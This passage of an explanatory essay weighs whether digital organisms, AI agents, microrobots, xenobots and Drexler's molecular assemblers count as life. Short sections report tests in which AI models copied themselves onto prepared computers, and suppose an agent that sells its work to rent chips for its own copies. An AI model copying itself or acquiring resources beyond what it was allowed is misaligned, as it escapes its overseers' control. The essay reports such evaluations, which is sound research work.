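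In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs that fought for control of a simulated computer. Each new program faced the previous winners rather than a fixed test. The programs got better at beating opponents they had never met, but those from separate runs also came to behave more alike, whereas the Cambrian explosion was notable for its growing variety.

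### How many AI agents can run

Copying an AI model is as easy as copying any large file, but running it takes a share of an expensive chip. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The possible number of agents therefore depends on how many sessions the world's chips can run at once.

In November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could handle. The natural logarithm of 4.6 is 1.53, so capacity grew at a continuous rate of 1.53 a year. The doubling time was

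0.69 / 1.53 = 0.45 years, or about 5.4 months.

A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The 90% range is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, which puts the doubling time between 5.1 and 5.8 months. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came mostly from newer chips that suit agents better, because agents need a lot of fast memory to keep track of long tasks.

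Epoch AI expects the capacity to run AI agents to grow more slowly. By its measure, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but the next generation will do only 2.2 times as much as the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, total capacity would eventually double about every seven months. All of these figures are theoretical, and in one check a GB300 achieved only half the calculated output. More capacity also doesn't necessarily mean more agents, since companies can use better chips to run larger models instead of more copies.

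Three things limit how many agents can run:

- **Chips.** High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in making them. From projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, Li and Bye estimate that the resulting chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Working without a break, the agents using the best models would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.
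- **Power.** Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which one megawatt supported 61,400 agents on GB300 chips and 2,600 on H200s. At the higher figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors.
- **Money.** If only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, Li and Bye calculate, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading AI companies are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and only if their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year.

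The money estimate suggests that there could be more agents than anyone will pay for, but another analysis by Epoch AI points towards a shortage, with rising prices for the best models. Some demand is certainly growing faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. That growth can't continue for long, and those researchers are not typical customers.

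People build and pay for the chips and power stations, so a doubling every 5.4 months reflects growth in an industry's output rather than in a self-reproducing population. An AI model can supply all the information needed to make a copy of itself but none of the hardware, so its closure is far from complete.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

Published tests suggest that AI models can do at least part of the job of copying themselves without help. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that two models had copied themselves on computers prepared for the test. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could complete many of the steps in simplified settings, but thought they were unlikely to complete the whole process under real conditions.

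The best models are much better now, so these results are a poor guide to what they can currently do. Even a model that copied itself reliably would still depend on chips that somebody else had made and was paying to run. Its population could grow quickly for a while, as that of Ray's ancestor did in an empty soup, but it would stop growing once it had filled the available machines.

### Speed and intelligence

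A growing population of software minds might not become more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far beyond the human level.

He imagines a virtual world populated by software minds. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change except that the world outside seems to slow down. At a thousand times the speed, they would live through a thousand years of history in one calendar year without becoming any cleverer. If the extra computing power goes into more minds, each one stays as capable as before, though the larger society may invent things faster. Speeding up the minds but not their surroundings gives them longer to think before each decision, which should improve their choices,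 but probably only up to a point, because they would have no more information.

Intelligence may also have a ceiling. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve by thinking faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no practical computer could calculate it. Hutter measures intelligence as the average success an agent would have across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The score can't exceed one. He doubts that humans are close to this maximum but can't rule it out, and he notes that a tiny advantage can still decide a contest.

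AI agents have become both faster and more capable. They finish many tasks several times faster than people, and the growth in METR's time horizons shows that they can complete tasks that earlier models could not do at all. The number of agents does not measure speed or capability. A hundred million copies of a model that cannot solve a problem may all fail in much the same way.

### Emulated minds

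Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, has also studied what would happen if software minds were copies of human ones. An emulated mind, which nobody can make yet, would be a scan of a person's brain detailed enough that a computer running it would think and behave as that person did.

Hanson argues that economic growth is limited by the time it takes to raise and train a human worker, which is about 20 years. Once one emulated engineer existed, companies could make another for the price of a computer to run it on. According to Hutter, Hanson estimated that such an economy could double every month or possibly every week, compared with every 15 years or so in the industrial era.

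If the population of emulated minds grew as fast as the economy, 13 doublings would turn one million of them into about 8.2 billion, nearly the number of living humans. That would take 13 weeks if the economy doubled weekly, or 13 months if it doubled monthly. But these rates extend Hanson's pattern of growth modes, which rests on only two transitions. Monthly doubling would also require the economy's mines, power stations and chip factories to produce their own replacements about that quickly, whereas a new chip factory currently takes years to build.

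AI agents already provide something like Hanson's copyable workers, without brain scans. So far, their capacity has doubled every five or six months, while the world economy has kept growing by a few percent a year. Agents mostly do software and office work, and an economy also needs people or machines to do everything else.

### Which of these programs are alive

The table applies the three common criteria for life and adds intelligence, because the futurists predict intelligent life. The entries for emulated minds are guesses, because no such minds exist.

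| Program | Copies itself | Passes on variations | Gets its own energy and materials | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra and Avida organisms | Yes | Yes | Only processor time and memory, on computers that people run | No |
| Replicators from random code | Yes | Yes | Only processor time and memory, on computers that people run | No |
| AI agents | Partly, in tests; normally people copy them | Companies make the changes, by training new versions | No | Yes |
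| Emulated minds | Possibly | Yes, since a copy would keep whatever the original had learned | Only if they controlled their own hardware | Yes |

Digital organisms come closest to being alive, if processor time counts as food. Their status is less certain by Ray's own definition, because their evolution levelled off. AI agents could move closer to being alive without any advance in biology or robotics. An agent that sold its work and used the money to rent chips for itself and its copies would be feeding itself roughly as people do when they buy groceries.

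## Robots smaller than a millimetre

The futurists predict that some artificial beings, unlike digital organisms and AI agents, will have physical bodies too small to see. Engineers have now built robots almost that small with working computers inside, but no factory of such robots operates on its own.

### Smart dust

In the late 1990s Kristofer Pister and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed fitting a sensor, a computer, a transmitter and a power supply into about a cubic millimetre. They called the idea smart dust and took it to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kahn, Katz and Pister (1999), in *Next Century Challenges*, argued that the hardware was becoming feasible but that a way to link the specks, or "motes", into useful networks was still missing. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, one plan was to give each mote a silicon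 wing so that it would spin to the ground like a maple seed. Another was to drop motes from drones at 30,000 feet. Motes at the time had a volume of 63 cubic millimetres, about the size of a small pea.

Sensor networks came before dust-sized sensors. Berkeley researchers built larger motes from off-the-shelf parts and wrote an operating system for them, TinyOS, which many other groups adopted. Engineers also agreed on a low-power radio standard that many smart-home devices now use. Sensors smaller than a cubic millimetre took longer. In 2018 a team including University of Michigan engineers described a light-powered temperature sensor, with its own processor, that took up 0.04 cubic millimetres.

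Pister predicted that wireless sensor networks would dominate the "post-PC era", as heise's *Smart Dust* reports. Smartphones dominated it instead. Sensors spread almost everywhere, but mostly inside phones, cars and buildings, which already have batteries or mains power. A loose speck of smart dust has to collect its own energy and get its readings to a receiver, and for most purposes a coin-sized sensor with a battery is probably cheaper and easier to use.

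### The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots

In December 2025, groups at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced robots that could swim as well as sense and compute. The Michigan group designed the computer and the Pennsylvania group designed the propulsion, according to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025). Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare the robots' size to that of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*.

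| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Size | 210 or 270 × 340 × 50 micrometres |
| Power | about 100 nanowatts, from solar cells |
| Memory | about 500 bits |
| Swimming speed | 3–5 micrometres a second |
| Turning speed | 0.1–0.3 degrees a second |
| Temperature resolution | 0.2 °C |

At these speeds, a robot takes one to two minutes to travel its own length and at least 20 minutes to turn full circle. In *Researchers build world's smallest autonomous robots*, Jacobs gives a speed of about one body length a second, which is closer to what the Pennsylvania group achieved with earlier robots running at a higher voltage.

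The robot has four platinum electrodes and no moving parts. When the computer makes some electrodes positive and others negative, a current passes through the surrounding water. The electric field moves ions (charged particles) in the water, the ions drag the water along, and the flow carries the robot. Fourteen electrode patterns make it swim straight, swim in an arc or turn on the spot.

The computer has 512 bits of memory, which hold 32 instructions of 11 bits each, 16 stored 8-bit numbers, and four more 8-bit numbers that it is working on. The designers packed whole actions, such as measuring the temperature, into single instructions to get useful behaviour out of so little memory. Researchers load a program with flashes of light, starting with a passcode so that random flickering doesn't overwrite the memory. They used different passcodes to make two robots in the same dish follow different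 paths.

Lassiter and colleagues tested the temperature sensor in two ways. First, they put robots in cooled liquid and let it warm up. The robots reported the liquid's temperature by changing direction in a coded pattern, and the decoded readings agreed with a separate thermometer. In the second test, a robot had to find warmer water. It swam in an arc if the water was colder than at its last reading and turned on the spot if it was warmer. When the researchers cooled one side of the bath, the robot wandered until it reached warmer water. When they reversed the temperature difference, it travelled back.

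Nobody steered the robot during this test, so it is fair to call it autonomous. But the rule it followed is about as simple as the one bacteria use to find food. It also needed water with a little hydrogen peroxide and a lamp at least a fifth as bright as sunlight.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives the cost as a penny each, but Lassiter and colleagues estimate that figure for mass production. They estimate that the existing robots cost less than a dollar each, which also looks low. They quote about $10,000 per square millimetre of chip design for roughly 100 copies, so a robot of this size would cost about $7.

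### Why small size is hard

If a robot becomes ten times smaller in every dimension, its solar cells collect 100 times less light and any battery stores 1,000 times less energy. If the whole Pennsylvania–Michigan robot were a good lithium battery, storing 2 joules per cubic millimetre, it would hold about 7 millijoules, enough to supply 100 nanowatts for only 20 hours.

Light can power the robot for months, but the solar cells cover most of its surface and leave little room for the computer. Swimming uses about 60 of the 100 nanowatts available. Transistors also leak current when idle, and the smallest modern ones leak too much for such a small power supply, so the Michigan engineers used an older, larger type and accepted a tiny memory. Lassiter and colleagues think newer chip technology could increase the memory nearly 100-fold if the leakage stays low enough.

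Water also feels much thicker to a small swimmer. Engineers compare inertia with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow, using the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × length / viscosity

The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, is around a million for a human swimmer but only about 0.001 for this robot, so the robot stops almost as soon as it stops pushing. A paddle that simply swings back and forth would not propel it, because the return stroke undoes the forward one.

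Other designs get around this problem. *Modular electronic microrobots with on board sensor-program steered locomotion* (2025) describes robots that push themselves along by releasing gas bubbles. Researchers at Cornell University instead built paddles with two hinges that bend one after the other, so the return stroke follows a different path.

In September 2026 the Cornell group reported using 54 of these paddles to pump water towards warmer or cooler regions, depending on the temperature the device sensed. Perreira (2026), in *Cornell researchers synchronize 54 microscopic robotic paddles that sense temperature*, explains that the device changes its own surroundings through feedback, because the moving water carries heat and so alters the next temperature reading. However, the paddles are fixed in a laboratory array and are not free-moving robots (gazzetta.gr, *Μικρορομπότ εμπνευσμένα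 από τερμίτες και πυγολαμπίδες*).

Radio is difficult at this scale because an efficient antenna is usually about a quarter of a wavelength long. For 2.4-gigahertz Wi-Fi, that is 3 centimetres, or 90 times the length of the robot. An antenna as short as the robot would need a frequency above 200 gigahertz, which water absorbs strongly.

Light has a much shorter wavelength than radio waves. In *Scalable reflective communication for microscopic electronics*, Campbell, Skelil and colleagues (2026) describe a way for microscopic devices to send data with light without carrying a light source. They coated a tiny metal mirror with a plastic film whose reflectivity changes with voltage. An outside detector reads the changes in a laser beam reflected from the mirror. They made patches of film as small as 3 by 3 micrometres, and one transmitter ran for more than a billion cycles, though its signal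 became much weaker. Light-powered chips used the system to send temperature readings.

At 10,000 cycles a second, even this transmitter needs about 10 nanowatts per square micrometre. The smallest patch would use nearly all the swimming robot's power, so the robot would have to send data more slowly.

The Pennsylvania–Michigan robots cannot signal one another directly. A $15 million project involving four universities is studying whether such small machines can work as a team, according to *Cornell leads $15 million effort to build teams of microscopic robots* (2026). One possible use is spotting fungal infections in crops.

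### The Landauer limit

Physics allows far more computing at this scale than present robots do. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information requires at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. A supply of 100 nanowatts, or 10^−7 joules a second, would therefore allow at most

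10^−7 / (2.87 × 10^−21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^13 erasures a second.

If the robot erased all 512 bits of its memory a thousand times a second, the minimum power needed to do so would be about one 70-millionth of the power it has.

If each calculation erased only one bit, about 600 robots working at the Landauer limit could match Kurzweil's figure for a human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Real calculations erase many bits, so it would take considerably more robots, unless engineers learned to build computers that avoid most erasures.

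The best AI chips use very roughly 10^−13 joules for a simple 4-bit operation, about 35 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Part of that gap will probably remain, because heat would cause frequent random errors in circuits working close to that minimum.

### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

None of these electronic robots can copy itself. The best-known microscopic robots that do something similar are made of living frog cells. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from early embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* (*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, 2021). About 3,000 of these cells stick together in a ball and grow cilia, beating hairs that make the ball swim. These clusters, called xenobots, usually last 10 to 14 days.

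The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers placed 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells.
2. The xenobots pushed some of the loose cells into piles as they swam around.
3. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop into new swimming balls over five days.
4. The researchers moved the largest offspring to a fresh dish, added more loose cells and repeated the process.

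Loose cells left alone did not form new xenobots, so the parents' movement mattered. The process stopped after one generation of offspring in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters designs and keeps the best, to find a better parent shape in simulation. The result was a C shape, which gathers loose cells in its opening. The researchers carved parents into this shape, and three trials produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the shortest trial early.

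Critics doubted that this was reproduction in the usual sense. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* quotes the science editor John Timmer, who objected that the xenobots weren't making true copies of themselves. Some biologists added that balls of embryonic frog tissue had been familiar in laboratories for decades as "animal caps". The parents also contribute none of their own cells to the offspring, and people have to supply fresh ones. Joshua Bongard, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the team calls the process replication rather than reproduction.

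Timmer's objection is strongest on inheritance. The C-shaped parents produced ball-shaped offspring, so the improvement disappeared after one generation. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledge that xenobots have no clear equivalent of von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and description. The cells' frog genes don't record the shape that the researchers carved. The experiment does resemble von Neumann's scheme in providing a reservoir of ready-made parts, which here are frog cells.

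Even in the team's simulation of what xenobots might do, growth was not exponential. Simulated xenobots switched on lights by accidentally pushing wires together, and the program divided the offspring from each dish between two new dishes. If every dish had led to two more, 50 rounds would have produced about 10^15 dishes. But many lines died out, and the xenobots switched on only 5,024 lights in total, a number that grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Michael Levin, another member of the team, thinks feeding xenobots might let them keep making piles indefinitely, but they would still need a supply of loose cells.

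### Parts and intelligence

No microscopic robot yet makes its own parts. The Pennsylvania–Michigan robots start as chips from a commercial factory, and researchers then thin them, add electrodes and cut them free. Xenobots assemble cells from frog embryos. Small size alone doesn't prevent something from making most of its own parts. A bacterium makes nearly all of its parts, and the Pennsylvania–Michigan robot has the volume of a few million bacteria. Bacteria build themselves with molecular machinery, and engineers cannot yet design artificial machines to replace it.

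Present robots also have too little computing power to be intelligent individually. At the efficiency of the best AI chips, 100 nanowatts would power about a million operations a second. A small language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs roughly 800 million operations to produce one token, so the robot would take more than 13 minutes per token, even if it used no power for swimming. At four bits per parameter, the model would also need about three million times the robot's memory.

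Dividing a model among many robots would ease the memory problem but require a lot of communication. Campbell and colleagues estimate that their transmitter could use as little as 20 picojoules to send a bit, which is still about as much energy as an efficient AI chip uses for 200 operations. Simple robots might work together by following local rules, as termites do when they build mounds, but general intelligence would be much harder to spread across such a network.

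For now, most of the intelligence would have to be in a larger computer that collects the robots' reports and sends them new programs. Lassiter and colleagues already propose a central controller to pass messages between robots that cannot communicate directly.

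## Drexler's molecular assembler

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for more than forty years that people could design their own counterpart to the molecular machinery of bacteria. In *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), he suggested starting with new proteins that would hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the molecular assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one after another. Assemblers that also copied themselves would be the nano-scale life that the futurists forecast. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the calculations. He calls this exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would allow before anyone can build it.

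### How an assembler would work

When chemists mix two liquids, the molecules collide at random, and the chemists choose conditions under which most collisions give the right product. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and press it against one chosen spot. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. One example appears in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News:

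1. The arm pushes a tool with carbon at its tip into a strained bond in the unfinished object, and the carbon bonds to the object.
2. The arm twists the tool by a quarter turn, which breaks one of the two bonds between the carbon and the tool.
3. The arm pulls back, which breaks the other bond and leaves the carbon in place.

Small arms could work quickly because they would have little distance to cover. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas (2000) describes a 4-million-atom arm from *Nanosystems* whose tip would move at one centimetre a second. At that speed, moving 10 nanometres would take a millionth of a second, so the arm could perform about a million operations a second. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10^15 operations.

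*Nanosystems* also describes a much cruder "minimal assembler", which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises. It would have about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts, and fit in a cube 100 nanometres wide. It would float in a liquid full of ready-made molecules, each with a reactive end and a "handle" for the machine to grip. Pressure pulses in the liquid would supply power and instructions, because different pistons inside the machine would respond to different pressures. The machine would perform about 200 operations a second, copy itself in about a day and could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations.

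The minimal assembler would have low closure because chemists would have to supply its molecules and an outside computer would have to supply its instructions. The design also has no way to detach a finished copy without spoiling the clean, helium-filled space inside the parent.

### From one assembler to a tonne

In 1986 Drexler had imagined a more independent replicator, with its own tape of instructions and a simple computer. He thought it would need fewer than 150 million atoms but assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

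If its atoms weigh as much as carbon atoms on average, about 2 × 10^−26 kilograms each, one replicator weighs 2 × 10^−17 kilograms. The number of replicators in a tonne is then

1,000 / (2 × 10^−17) = 5 × 10^19

and the number of doublings needed to produce them from a single replicator is

log₂(5 × 10^19) ≈ 65.4.

At 1,000 seconds per doubling, a single replicator would multiply into a tonne of replicators in about 18 hours. Most of that time would pass without any visible result. After ten hours there would be about 68 billion replicators, but together they would weigh only 1.4 milligrams. Growing from a kilogram to a tonne would take less than three hours.

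Assemblers that copied themselves more slowly would still reach a total mass of one tonne, but later. The minimal assembler is lighter, so it would need about 71 doublings, which would take about ten weeks at one doubling a day.

Errors could slow growth much more. Suppose a single misplaced atom ruins a copy. With one error in 10^8 operations, a billion-atom copy would contain ten errors on average, and only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect. The population would then double about every six months instead of every 17 minutes, and producing the first tonne would take more than 30 years. At the same error rate, about four in five copies of the minimal assembler would be perfect, because it has so few atoms. A larger replicator would need either a much lower error rate or a design that still works with some atoms out of place.

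A single assembler would be useless for making anything large. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a machine placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on having vast numbers of assemblers, and self-copying is the obvious way to get them. With unlimited supplies, his replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but he noted that the bottle of chemicals supplying them would run dry long before then.

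### The debate with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). In a 2001 Scientific American article, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible because of what he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

The fat-fingers problem is lack of space. About ten atoms take part in a typical reaction, and Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they could not all fit. The sticky-fingers problem is that a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying and be unable to release it.

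Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that no assembler design had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so the machine only has to position the whole molecule. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins. Drexler's twist-and-pull reaction shows how a tool might release its load.

Smalley then criticized the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so an assembler with enzyme-like tools could make only things that survive in water. Living cells cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect and correct errors.

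Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and machines that positioned the molecules would give them more control over similar reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules or their positions, or choose a different product. They could include spare parts to deal with errors, as they do in other complex machines.

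In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way and an arm with a few simple movements can't guide them all. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably. He also accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying nanobots.

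Smalley's claim about water was weak, because Alexander Klibanov of MIT had shown in the 1980s that even some natural enzymes keep working in nearly dry organic solvents. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, announced that Smalley now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools, but he had accepted them only in a liquid.

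The objection about the short list of reactions was stronger. Drexler could cite calculations, but nobody had yet built anything through a long series of mechanical reactions.

### The National Academies review

The US Congress asked the National Academies whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures, could produce materials and devices. In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee answered that it could if the materials and devices were only moderately complex. The committee also considered the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their speed, error rate and efficiency. It found the idea hard to evaluate because so many key concepts had not been demonstrated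 experimentally. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it with tools that did not exist.

The committee placed Drexler's work in a tradition of visionary engineering, alongside Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which reached space within half a century, and recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments, less than Drexler's supporters had hoped for. In a post on Foresight's website, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Christine still called the report "quite good" by Washington's standards.

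Three years earlier, Kurzweil (2003) had told Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that there was a consensus that assembly at this scale was feasible. The review found no such consensus, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, still found none about a decade later. Open Philanthropy noted that the review had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, and that Britain's Royal Society had dismissed molecular manufacturing, though apparently it was referring to Drexler's earlier assemblers rather than his later factories.

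### Gray goo and its physical limits

*Engines of Creation* warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could out-compete natural ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators would not have to be gray or gooey.

Freitas calculated how quickly it could happen. If a replicator of 70 million atoms copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing slowed it down, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours. Several physical limits make this impossible:

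- **Material.** Most rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, so the replicators would have to feed on living things. These contain little sulphur, which could make copying up to 41 times slower for the designs that Freitas examined.
- **Distance.** Replicators drifting on the wind would take about a month to reach the whole Earth from one place, although an attacker could release them in many places at once.
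- **Energy and heat.** Freitas estimated that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat. If they multiplied too quickly, they would cook their own food supply.

Heat sets the tightest limit. The table converts Freitas's figures for the shortest possible final doubling, in which the replicators consume the second half of the biosphere. His simplified model of Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at about 8 °C.

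| Highest average temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Once heat becomes the limit, the replicators can add only a fixed mass each day. Growth changes from exponential to linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In the 27 °C case, this happens when the replicators weigh 0.001% as much as all living things. The remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

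Freitas chose 4 °C of warming as roughly the level that people would notice immediately, and wrote that gray goo staying below it would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. His own formulas give 20 months for the last doubling alone, and about as long again for all the earlier ones combined. Either way, people would have time to respond if they were watching for unusual heat and had defences ready.

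The conclusion depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency heat would offer little protection. But Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

Energy and heat would also limit replicators in space. An asteroid has no living things to eat, so replicators there would have to run on sunlight or bring their own power source. They would have to get rid of their heat by radiating it away.

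### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Drexler later decided that useful manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a self-contained replicator would be needlessly complex and inefficient, because it would have to carry equipment for every task.

The alternative is a "nanofactory", perhaps small enough for a desktop, in which specialised machines stay in fixed places and conveyors carry parts between them. The smallest machines join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger ones join those blocks into bigger blocks. If each stage combined a thousand pieces, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains, ten stages would be enough to get from molecules to a car. (A thousand multiplied by itself ten times is 10^30, more than the number of atoms in a car.)

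Nanofactories could still multiply exponentially, since one of their products could be another nanofactory. *Nanosystems* gives a doubling time of less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. But people would have to supply the molecules, the power and the instructions. None of the small machines inside could reproduce or feed itself, so by the usual criteria none would be alive. Drexler's mature proposal therefore describes very productive industrial equipment rather than a population of nano-sized creatures.

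In 2004 Drexler said he regretted using the term "gray goo", because it had caused fears that interfered with research on nanotechnology that didn't copy itself. According to Open Philanthropy, he and Phoenix still think dangerous free-living replicators are physically possible, but that they would exist only if someone deliberately designed them. They worry more about nanofactories that make weapons cheaply.

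### What exists in 2026

Researchers have followed two routes towards molecular manufacturing. The "hard" route uses scanning probe microscopes, which move a very fine tip across a surface and can push or lift single atoms. The "soft" route uses molecules such as DNA and proteins, which assemble themselves in water.

Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, traces the hard route to an assembler, moving atoms one at a time, back to 1990. That year, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms weakly attached to very cold nickel. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force to pick up and put down single silicon atoms, which form strong bonds, at 78 kelvins (−195 °C). Both experiments rearranged atoms on a flat surface, while an assembler would have to build upwards.

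Researchers have reported steps in that direction, using an inverted form of the scanning tunnelling microscope with specially designed molecules as tools. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, singly and in patterns, then adding further pairs to build carbon chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, describes adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it at chosen positions.

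The tools in these experiments released the carbon, which answers the sticky-fingers objection. The experiments also lengthen Smalley's list of workable reactions, though it remains short. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to molecular manufacturing: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first, and the carbon chains are a start on the second.

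An assembler is still very far off. A microscope that added two atoms a minute without making a mistake would need 19 years to place the 20 million atoms of a minimal assembler, though many tools working at once would shorten this. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* predicts that the first assembler will almost certainly be a large, slow machine of this kind, perhaps a modified microscope with several heads.

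Researchers on the soft route can make much larger structures. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a planned shape. In 2017 Xiaojin He and colleagues used origami tiles to make a pattern that copied itself. Each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light roughly doubled the number of copies, and 24 cycles produced more than 7 million. This was exponential growth of an artificial molecular structure, but the structures copied only their pattern, and the researchers had to supply finished tiles and operate the lights and heaters.

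Work on synthetic cells has come closer to full self-reproduction by building on existing life. In 2016 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They made its DNA chemically and put it into an existing cell, whose ribosomes and membrane allowed the new genome to start working. Other groups want to build a cell from purified molecules. They have reproduced separate functions, such as copying DNA, inside artificial membranes, but combining these in a cell that also makes its own ribosomes is much harder.

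### What bacteria prove

Bacteria show that molecular replicators can exist, so any argument that machines of this size cannot copy themselves must be wrong. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, about as quickly as the replicator Drexler proposed in 1986, despite the constant jostling of molecules at room temperature.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on other organisms for food. He thinks the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be a lichen, which grows very slowly. Some cyanobacteria are exceptions to his claim about bacteria, since they need only light, water, air and dissolved minerals. But they typically take many hours to double, which supports his broader suggestion that a replicator able to live on simple materials will copy itself more slowly.

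Bacteria are much weaker evidence for the other abilities that Drexler's machines would need. All known organisms need water to grow, partly because water helps fold their proteins. Szabo raises the possibility that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. Nobody has shown this, but bacteria don't rule it out, because their machinery is so different.

Cells do follow designs, within limits. A ribosome builds whatever protein its instructions specify, and drug companies use this to make bacteria produce human insulin. But a ribosome joins amino acids into chains and cannot lay down metal or diamond, so engineers would need new machinery to build a radio that way.

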